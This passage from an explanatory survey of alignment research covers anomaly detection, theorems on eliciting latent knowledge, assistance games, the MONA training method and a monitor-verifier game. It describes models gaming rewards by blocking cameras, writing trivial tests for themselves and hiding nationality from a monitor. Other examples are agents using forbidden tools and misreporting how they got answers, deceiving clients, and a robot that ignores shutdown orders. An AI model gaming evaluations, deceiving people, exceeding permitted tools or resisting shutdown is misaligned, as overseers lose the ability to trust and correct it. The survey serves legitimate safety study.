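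Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection have also had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with correct answers, then had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The best detector, which could also learn from the unlabelled test questions, averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. An AUROC of 0.791 means that it ranked a normal answer as more suspicious than a faulty one about a fifth of the time.

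No detector worked on every model and task. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so a detector could do well by detecting the name alone. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks. A developer who tested only the earlier version would have overestimated how well the detector could recognise faulty reasoning.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports better results.

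This 2026 paper measures how far a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new input, without using the model's internal activity. On language models with backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), the method's AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even when the attacker had disguised the model's internal activity. Backdoors are a good first test because researchers know exactly which inputs should be flagged. But the paper's evidence on other kinds of anomaly is preliminary, and a planted trigger may be easier to detect than a way of fooling cameras that a system has found for itself.

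### What the 2026 theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. These represent facts, decisions and rewards as points, with arrows showing which influence which. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker can observe that fact.

Let Y be whether the diamond is in the vault. Y influences the camera images, and the images influence both the system's answer and the evaluator's judgement of that answer. The reward depends on the answer and the judgement. Y does not directly influence the evaluator, who must infer it from the images.

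An answer is truthful if it matches Y. It is honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, A:

Pr_A(Y = answer | what the system observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = any other value | what the system observes)

If the system's model gives theft a probability of 70 percent, "gone" is the honest answer even if the diamond turns out to be safe. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine Y. Two further theorems show how rewarding true answers can still fail to teach honesty.

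The first covers an evaluator who, during training, makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Any system that earns the highest possible reward in every situation must then reproduce those mistakes. They call such a system an evaluation simulator, a general form of the human simulator. Random slips don't have this effect, because the system can't anticipate them.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. The argument follows the table of reporters above:

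1. During training, the true answer and the answer the evaluator believes are always the same, so both earn full reward.
2. An honest system and an evaluation simulator can therefore both behave perfectly.
3. A training method that has no preference among systems that perform equally well may produce either one.
4. Where the evaluator would be wrong, the two give different answers.

So no method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the theorem shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely that is. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions rather than others that perform equally well, and they might happen to produce honest ones. The Alignment Research Center expects this tendency to be enough in simple simulated vaults, where it sees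 little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn.

The proofs also make assumptions that limit how well they fit the vault. Two of the theorems, one on honesty and truthfulness and one on predictable mistakes, apply when a system's decision affects nothing but its reward. A reporter answering questions meets this condition, but a planner that moves the diamond does not. All the results concern questions about the value of a single variable and assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

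That last assumption removes the difficulty that most of the 2021 report is about. A predictor might represent the world in terms that match nothing in a person's understanding, so even an honest reporter would need a complicated translation to say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this mismatch accounted for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

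Friedl and colleagues call for formal proposals and for experiments on training honest systems, including methods that base feedback on a system's internal workings, but they don't offer a solution. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use internal workings, because they rely on more than behaviour. Developers would still have to show that these methods work on tampering that nobody introduced deliberately.

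## Robots that share the person's goal but see more than the person

The vault's planner looked for actions that people would approve of when they watched the video. Some researchers propose removing approval from the objective. The robot would instead pursue what the person really wants, without knowing at first what that is, and would use ratings, orders and choices only as evidence about it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game:

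1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value θ (theta), which describes what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, though both players know how likely each value was.
2. Both players see the current situation, and each chooses an action.
3. Both earn the same reward. It depends on θ, so the robot can only estimate it.
4. Each player sees what the other did, the situation changes, and they return to step 2.

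In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 points so that the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. The person teaches and the robot learns without being told to, because they share the same reward.

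### A rating as evidence

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants the toys either on the shelf or in a box, and the robot considers the two equally likely. The right place is worth 10 points and the wrong place nothing. On Monday the robot puts the toys on the shelf, and the owner looks in and gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The robot could also hang a picture of a tidy room across the doorway that day, which would earn a thumbs-up whatever the owner wanted. On Tuesday the robot chooses again where to put the toys.

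| Robot's choice on Monday | Chance of a thumbs-up | Expected points on Monday | Expected points on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the view clear | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Hang the picture | 100% | 5 | 5 |

A robot trained to collect thumbs-ups hangs the picture. A robot in an assistance game leaves the view clear, because it learns nothing from a thumbs-up it would have received anyway. If it hung the picture, the probability that the owner wants the shelf would stay at (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5 by Bayes' rule, and the robot would have to guess on Tuesday.

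In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use causal influence diagrams to derive the general result. A robot that learns in this way can have no reason to influence the person's feedback except to make it more informative about the person's goal. They assume that the feedback affects the world only through the robot's actions, that the goal itself doesn't depend on the feedback, and that the feedback reveals nothing else about how the world works. Even then, seeking information can cause harm, as in their example of a robot that forcibly interrogates someone about their preferences.

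### When both players see only part of the world

In the original game, θ is the only thing that one player sees and the other doesn't. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) also let each player see only part of the world, and ask what the best pair of policies looks like.

In their first example, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 points on average. The best assistant therefore reveals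 its failures, unlike the one Lang and colleagues analysed, which learned to hide them to get better ratings.

But an assistant with the right goal sometimes has reason to reduce what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues define an action as "observation interference" if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing the true situation, but not the reverse. For example, a full list is more informative than the same list with random entries deleted.

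They avoid the word "deception" because interference leaves a person who knows the assistant's policy less certain, but not systematically wrong.

### Private information

A user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, of which there are ten. The assistant can remove any of them from the list, and only it can see which ones work with the user's other software. Installing a version that works earns 1 point, and any other choice earns nothing.

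If four versions are available and one works, a user with the full list has a 25 percent chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant deletes the other three, the user will choose correctly, even without knowing that the assistant has shortened the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference.

This seems to contradict a classic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, since they can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of one action. A user who knows the rule "delete whatever won't work" can learn from the short list which versions work. The full list doesn't show this, so in this sense the short list adds information. Emmons and colleagues also prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies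 in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. More information can leave all players worse off when their interests conflict, but here the user and the assistant have the same interests.

Judging whole policies has odd consequences, though. An assistant that knows a door is locked could show the user this by trying the handle in front of them, so leaving the handle alone counts as interference.

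The assistant never needs to delete entries if it has no private information, or if it can tell the user everything it knows without any drawback. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the second condition often holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

### Finding out what the person prefers

In another example, a user picks one of two computers for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors (CPUs), one from Intel and one from AMD. Later, the assistant must choose for the user between a CPU machine and one built around graphics processors (GPUs). Getting the favourite brand now is worth 1 point to the user, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10.

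With an honest display, the user picks their favourite brand. The assistant doesn't learn whether they prefer a GPU, so it has to guess later. If all preferences are equally likely, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6 points. If the assistant falsely displays one of the computers as a GPU machine, the user's choice reveals which type they prefer. The user gets the right brand only half the time, but the expected total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 points.

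This comes closer to ordinary deception than the shortened list, since the user believes in a GPU machine that doesn't exist. The user and the assistant could avoid the false display by agreeing that choosing the left-hand computer means "I prefer GPUs", but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that people would choose computers this way. The assistant also has no need to interfere if it and the user can tell each other what they know. It can easily ask the user about a single decision, but asking about hundreds would be tiresome.

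### People who choose imperfectly

An assistant can have reason to interfere even if it and the user have the same information. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives both values, or a short summary that says only which option is better. After reading the summary, the user values the better option at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

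Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose by the rule from the first section, with β = 1, which makes mistakes more likely when the options seem close in value.

| What the user reads | Right choice if the better option is worth 7 | Right choice if it is worth 1 | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 99.9% | 73.1% | 3.862 |
| Short summary | 98.2% | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The summary causes a few mistakes when the stakes are high but prevents many more when they are low. Its advantage is under 2 percent and depends on how people choose. When β is below about 0.77, the manual is better. Someone who never makes a mistake gets 4 points with either. Free communication doesn't remove this incentive, because the problem is that the user has too much to consider.

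Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game that combines private information with imperfect choice. Each of five products has one quality that only the user sees and another that only the assistant can see, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The assistant has looked at its quality for two of the products. It may hide products before the user chooses, and it hides those it expects to be worst. The average payoffs for two extreme kinds of user can be calculated exactly:

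| Products hidden | User who chooses at random | User who always picks the best they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the random user, the assistant should leave only one product visible and in effect make the choice itself. For the careful user, it should hide only the product it thinks is worst, because hiding a product also stops the user from using what they know about it. In the simulations, assistants had reason to hide more products when they had more private information, and no reason to hide any when they had none. Emmons and colleagues did not test any of this on people.

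### What a ban on altered views would cost

A rule that an assistant must never alter what people see would forbid all of this. The rule would do almost no harm in the manual example and a lot in the example with two computers. In the example with the list of versions, the assistant could avoid most of the harm by marking entries as incompatible instead of deleting them. A ban therefore does the least harm where the assistant has another way to communicate, and developers would do well to provide one before imposing a ban. Emmons and colleagues suggest a milder safeguard, in which the assistant discloses any interference and the user can switch it off.

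An experiment suggests that altered displays can help. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, had 12 people land a simulated spacecraft, which they tended to let tilt too far. The assistant used each person's mistakes to learn how they misjudged the angle, then chose the display that should lead them to perceive the true angle. It exaggerated the tilt indicator, and people kept the craft significantly more level. Everyone flew without help first, so practice may account for part of the gain, although performance improved sharply when the assistant began helping.

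Emmons and colleagues' definition wouldn't count showing the pilot an exaggerated angle as interference, because someone who knew the exaggeration could work out the true angle. A rule against false readings would still forbid it. Reddy and colleagues' assistant is designed to make the pilot's beliefs accurate, which reduces evaluation error, whereas the robot with the picture in the doorway increases it. An inspector who found only that a display had been altered couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

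The right goal also doesn't guarantee that a robot will wait for permission. Earlier work showed that a robot unsure of a rational person's goal always does best to let that person switch it off, if the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that condition in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and can see whether the code is old or new, while only the user knows which of two operating system versions is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

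| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes only on version 2.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points. Garber and colleagues prove that giving either side more information never lowers the best achievable payoff. But more information can also make the best assistant ask less often, even when it is the user who learns more.

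### If the robot has the wrong model of the person

The main objection to assistance games is that the robot's inferences are only as good as its assumptions about the person. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer assumed that a thumbs-up always means the toys are in the right place, and forgot that the owner might be looking at a picture. The robot expects a rating to be just as informative with the picture up, so any small advantage, such as keeping out a draught, is enough reason to hang it. It gets its thumbs-up, becomes certain that the owner wants the shelf, and is wrong half the time.

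The robot can't detect this mistake from its data, because it never observes the true goal. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the designer has to specify how feedback depends on the goal. The usual assumption, that people choose well apart from random error, doesn't hold for feedback the robot has tampered with.

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how much harm a small error can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus in the robot's calculation. A robot with the error rates the risky action higher whatever θ is, so it takes that action even if the person orders it to shut down. In the 5 percent of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the robot loses 50 points, which lowers the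 average by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 points each, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can average 0.9 points. But the loss returns if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown order isn't available. Carey argues for safeguards that depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of a flawless model of human values.

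One reply is to make the robot uncertain about more things, including its model of the person. Carey doubts that this can go far enough, because no computer can reason about every possible goal and every possible world, and any shortcut may contain its own error. Hadfield-Menell (2021) partly agrees, arguing in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about will never stop making mistakes, however many orders it receives.

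Everitt and colleagues describe a different approach, in which the robot pursues the goal that the person *would have* given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the person and waiting. The robot gains nothing by hanging a picture, because that doesn't change what the person would have said under that policy. The designer no longer has to specify how feedback depends on the goal, but the robot has to predict accurately what would have happened. They also suggest building robots that don't resist changes to their own learning process, so that people can replace a faulty one.

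*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* raises the related objection that a robot that learns its goal from a reward signal might conclude that the goal is the signal itself, and that no observation could prove it wrong. Assistance games avoid this if the designer rules out such goals from the start, as Everitt and colleagues' assumptions do, but that again relies on the designer's model being right.

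### Agreeing on what an action means

An optimal pair of policies also works only if the two players understand each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy. In the office-supplies game, a choice of one paperclip and one staple means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person is working as though alone, but anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.55 if they are teaching. The difference is harmless there, but with the code for choosing computers, a user who reversed the two meanings would get the wrong type of machine every time and lose all 10 points. Hadfield-Menell proves that such mismatches can make performance arbitrarily bad, and calls for robots that can cope with people who use different strategies.

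The games are also hard to solve. Until recently, researchers had solved only small ones, with at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which only the person sees the state of the world and the robot sees only what the person does. They give algorithms that efficiently learn to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the value of the best joint policy, and prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

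## Two training methods meant to make misleading results unprofitable

Assistance games give the robot the person's own goal, but they depend on an accurate model of how the person behaves. Developers can instead keep a reward based on what an observer sees and change how training uses it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, whatever happens later. Li and colleagues, whose notation appears in the first section, train a second model to read everything the agent did and penalise the agent for any deception that a third model confirms.

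### Rewarding a step before its results are known

MONA is short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of

reward now + expected reward from all later steps

If an action today raises tomorrow's rating, the second term credits today's action with the increase, whether the room is tidier or only looks tidier. MONA replaces that term with a forecast:

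reward now + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

The optimisation is short-sighted because the program cuts each run into single steps and trains on each one separately. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve of a step whose benefits come much later. The overseer may be a person, a reward model or a hand-written formula, and can take weeks over a judgement, but the judgement must not depend on observing the action's results.

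In the earlier example, the robot could hang a picture of a tidy room across the doorway. Ordinary training would reinforce hanging the picture if the observer later approved of the result. Under MONA, the reward for hanging the picture depends only on how much the overseer thinks it will help with the cleaning. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because a step that merely looks pointless gets no reward.

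Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, meaning that it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the immediate result of its action, and the reward and approval for that action, but no later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step.

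### An agent that can block a camera

Their simplest test is a grid world based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. The grid is four by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes that the agent can push. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera points along the bottom row, and the run ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step, with a limit of 50 steps.

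If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the camera misses the other box falling in. The run continues, and the agent can push in the second box for another point. The intended reward subtracts a point for a second box, but the agent never receives that reward. Suppose that the proper route takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15:

| | Push in one box | Block the camera and push in both |
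|---|---|---|
| Reward the agent receives | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 |
| Intended reward | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 1 − 0.15 = −0.15 |

Blocking the camera costs 1.10 points of true performance but adds 2 points of evaluation error, so ordinary reinforcement learning selects it.

For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues computed the overseer's forecast as the intended reward that a policy doing the task properly would go on to earn from the agent's new position. Suppose the agent is five steps from finishing. A step towards finishing has a penalty of 0.01 and leads to a position worth 0.96, for a total of 0.95. A step towards blocking the camera has the same penalty but leaves the agent six steps from finishing, in a position worth 0.94, for a total of 0.93. The agent therefore heads for the hole. Neither total includes the point for the second box, which is many steps away.

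The researchers also tried agents that counted rewards several steps ahead, up to the full length of the run. The further ahead the agents counted, the more likely they were to block the camera. But looking only one step ahead works badly when the forecasts are noisy. In the example, the better step leads by only 0.02 points, so a small error can make the worse step look better. Agents with noisy forecasts needed a longer horizon to do the task well, presumably because they could then count the point for the first box directly. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without any blocking. But the right horizon depends on how many steps the trick takes, which developers usually won't know for a trick they haven't seen.

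Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this task. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes the final rates from their published data and adds a new experiment, shown in the last row.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
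| MONA with learned forecasts, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only by keeping the networks from ever discovering the trick. They started with a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task.

The exact forecasts came from a policy that had already solved the task, which no real overseer could supply for a hard problem. Heath therefore trained two models to predict how likely the agent was to do the task properly and how likely it was to cheat, and used the difference as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it seldom did the task either. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to have learned how to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence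 that learned approval is safe.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

In another experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Then it wrote a program and was rewarded for each of its own tests that the program passed. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but only ordinary training counted the program's score toward the reward for writing the tests.

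With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the task was to write a program that sorts a list, all ten tests used the same sorted list, so the program passed them by returning its input unchanged. Over ten training runs of each kind, ordinary training earned more measured reward, while MONA produced programs that did better on tests the model hadn't written. MONA didn't reward test coverage either, but it gave the model no reason to make its tests easier.

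The model could already solve such problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what it learned.

In the third experiment, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while finances matched it only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

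Ordinary training raised the average above 0.4 with almost no penalties, so the summaries must have carried information that the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

One run mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were nearly the same, so the penalty probably wasn't why the model didn't mention nationality. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before they began training it.

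The MONA paper also reports an unsuccessful experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled into it, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

### When approval depends on results

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. Nationality soon influenced the decisions again, because summaries that conveyed it scored better.

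Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on results. In the most cautious version, the overseer asks whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. The researchers used this second version in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

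A prediction market might forecast better than any single overseer, but it could also lead the overseer to approve a trick. Traders who noticed that a loan summary conveyed nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would see only the prediction. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What short sight costs

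An overseer who sees no use in a picture across the doorway may also fail to recognise a good plan. Suppose a step loses 1 point now and gains 5 points later. A MONA agent will prefer it to doing nothing only if the overseer expects it to gain more than 1 point later. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would have been unlikely to learn it.

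How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts are perfect, MONA produces the best possible policy. If the forecasts instead assume that a particular expert will finish the task, MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. MONA can therefore outperform imitation, but ordinary training will usually do better than MONA when its reward is accurate, as it is in Go. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They suggested keeping MONA for cases where developers don't trust their monitor and can't accept even rare hidden failures.

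MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. A flattering reply gets a thumbs-up immediately. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the camera-blocking agent happened to find the camera already blocked and the second box beside the hole, it would still have a reason to push the box in, because that push earns a point immediately.

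Developers can turn some of these tricks into multi-step ones by making the steps smaller. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately. MONA offers no protection against a cleaning robot hiding toys under the sofa if the robot's whole evening counts as one step, but someone has to judge every movement if each one counts as a step.

### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

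Li and colleagues leave the agent free to plan ahead and try to make deception too expensive. They describe training as a game:

1. The agent does the task and earns R_obs, a reward based on what the observer sees.
2. The monitor reads the complete trajectory. It either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. A verifier, which doesn't change during training, checks the monitor's statement and gives it a score v.

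The payoffs are

monitor: v

agent: R_obs − λv

where λ sets the price of deception. A perfect verifier would give +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, including false accusations and missed deceptions. By this formula, a false accusation would earn the agent a bonus, so in training Li and colleagues count negative scores as zero for the agent.

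They look for an equilibrium, in which the monitor makes the highest-scoring statement about every possible run and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. They prove that every finite game of this kind has one. To approach an equilibrium, they train the monitor more often than the agent, so the agent always faces a monitor that has adapted to its current behaviour. They prove that this procedure converges under idealised conditions, but describe convergence in practice as an open problem.

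### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the verifier is perfect and at least one of the truly best policies is honest. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is then free of deception, provided that each deceptive policy satisfies

λ × its average verified score > its evaluation error − the honest policy's evaluation error

The left-hand side is the average penalty, and the right-hand side is what the policy gains by misleading the observer.

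In the first section's example, the honest cleaning robot has J = 6 and J_obs = 6. The staged robot has J = 2 and J_obs = 7, so its evaluation error is 5. If c = 1 and the monitor exposes the staging every evening, the theorem requires λ to be above 5.

A much smaller penalty would be enough. The staged robot scores 7 − λ and the honest one scores 6, so staging gives a lower score whenever λ is above 1. The theorem's condition is stricter because it leaves out the 4 points of real cleaning that the staged robot loses. It is therefore sufficient even when a deceptive policy does the task as well as the honest one.

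Developers can't usually calculate λ from this condition, because it depends on the evaluation error they are trying to prevent. But if every reward lies between 0 and 1, deception can add at most 1 point per run, so Li and colleagues conclude that any λ above 1 is enough. This is too optimistic under their own scoring scale, because the verifier gives clear deception a score of 1 but substantial, less clear-cut deception only 0.5. In those less clear-cut cases, λ would have to be above 2 to outweigh a gain of a full point. Their published training settings don't include the λ they used.

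### Room for a mistaken verifier

Let ε be the largest gap, over all runs and statements, between the verifier's average score for a statement and the score a perfect verifier would give. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor stays accurate if ε < c/2.

The limit comes from runs in which the agent is honest. With c = 1, a correct report of no deception should score 0 and a false accusation −1. If ε is 0.4, the correct report scores at least −0.4 and the accusation at most −0.6, so the monitor still scores higher by telling the truth. If ε is 0.6, the correct report could score −0.6 and the accusation −0.4, and training could teach the monitor to accuse honest agents.

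Verifier error also raises the penalty needed. It can reduce the score for exposing the staged robot to 1 − ε and raise the score for a correct report that the honest robot did not deceive from 0 to ε, so the honest robot is penalised too. The gap between the two scores is then only 1 − 2ε.

| Verifier error ε | λ the theorem requires | λ that is enough for these two robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 5 | Above 1 |
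| 0.1 | Above 6.25 | Above 1.25 |
| 0.25 | Above 10 | Above 2 |
| 0.4 | Above 25 | Above 5 |

To keep errors low, Li and colleagues require each accusation to quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence against it and explain the connection in one sentence. A simple program checks that both quotations appear in the record, so the verifier, a language model, only has to decide whether they support the explanation.

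Their experiments broadly agree with the theorem. The verifier accepted about half of the invalid accusations when it lacked the check on quotations, and rejected 87 percent of the valid ones when it didn't write out its reasoning before its verdict. In both cases the agent kept using a forbidden tool in nearly every run, compared with less than 1 percent of runs in the four versions with a measured error below 0.5. But no version had an error between 0.485 and 1.013, so the experiments can't show whether the limit is at 0.5.

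The measured errors are also averages, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. Li and colleagues report an error of 0.176 for their main verifier, which is twice the 8.79 percent of valid accusations it rejected, because each wrong rejection changes a score from +1 to −1. If those rejections all concerned one kind of deception, and the verifier rejected every accusation of that kind, the error for it would be 2, four times the limit, and the agent could profit from that deception every time.

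### Three tasks and three small models

Li and colleagues trained three agents, based on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The larger Qwen3 model also served as the verifier. They used three tasks:

- *Role-playing.* The agent plays a professional whose private work log records a serious mistake or deliberate misconduct, such as an accountant who miscalculated a client's tax returns on purpose. The client asks what went wrong.
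- *Search.* The agent answers factual questions by searching the web. It also has a lookup tool that gives the right answer, with instructions saying that it isn't authorised to use it.
- *Shopping.* The agent has to buy a product that matches a request, from a catalogue of 1.18 million. Two forbidden tools make this much easier.

In role-playing, a reward model scored the replies. It received the whole text, including the work log, but still gave high scores to misleading replies. In the other two tasks, the reward depended only on the answer or the purchase. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught all three agents to use the forbidden lookup tool in more than 99 percent of search runs. In 5 to 15 percent of runs, they also presented the answer as the product of an ordinary search.

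The five alternatives compared with the game were ordinary reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with added safety training, a fixed monitor that gives only a verdict, an agent trained to monitor its own reasoning, and an untrained version of the game's monitor. The paper's headline improvements of 26.0, 15.3 and 39.8 percent are percentage-point gaps between the game and the best alternative, averaged over the three models. Each cell below gives the best alternative's result and then the game's.

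| Measure | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-playing | 60.4% → 6.3% | 22.4% → 9.4% | 18.1% → 7.2% | 26.0 |
| Right answers without the forbidden tool | 21.3% → 38.2% | 27.6% → 46.8% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 15.3 |
| Successful purchases without a forbidden tool | 17.2% → 67.2% | 15.6% → 79.7% | 80.5% → 85.9% | 39.8 |

The best alternative varies by model and task. For the smaller Qwen3 model in the search task, it was the model before any of this training.

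The role-playing figure understates the improvement in one sense, because average deception fell by more than three quarters, from 33.6 to 7.6 percent. The paper describes the remaining rate as near zero, which is generous. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged the replies and agreed with human judges on 93.3 percent of a sample of 480. It therefore disagreed with people about as often as it found deception after training, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

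The game's lead in the shopping average comes mostly from the two smaller models, where it was 50 and 64 percentage points. On the largest model it was only 5.4. The published percentages and margins of error are consistent with 128 test purchases for that model, so the lead is about seven purchases and could easily be chance.

The search and shopping figures measure success within the rules more than honesty. An agent that openly used the lookup tool would fail on this measure without deceiving anyone. The instructions also stated the rule plainly, so the monitor could quote it. Accusations will be harder to prove when the rules aren't written down.

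Training the monitor mattered most in role-playing. With the untrained monitor, the three agents deceived the client in 60.4, 22.4 and 96.6 percent of replies. With a fixed monitor that gave only verdicts, deception fell early in training and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that once a single deceptive reply gets past a fixed monitor, it earns a reward, and training then makes such replies more common.

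Honesty lowered the agents' ratings. In role-playing, for all three models, the reward model scored agents trained with the game lower than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A client would presumably also prefer a pleasant explanation to a confession of fraud. As intended, the game traded some perceived performance for lower evaluation error.

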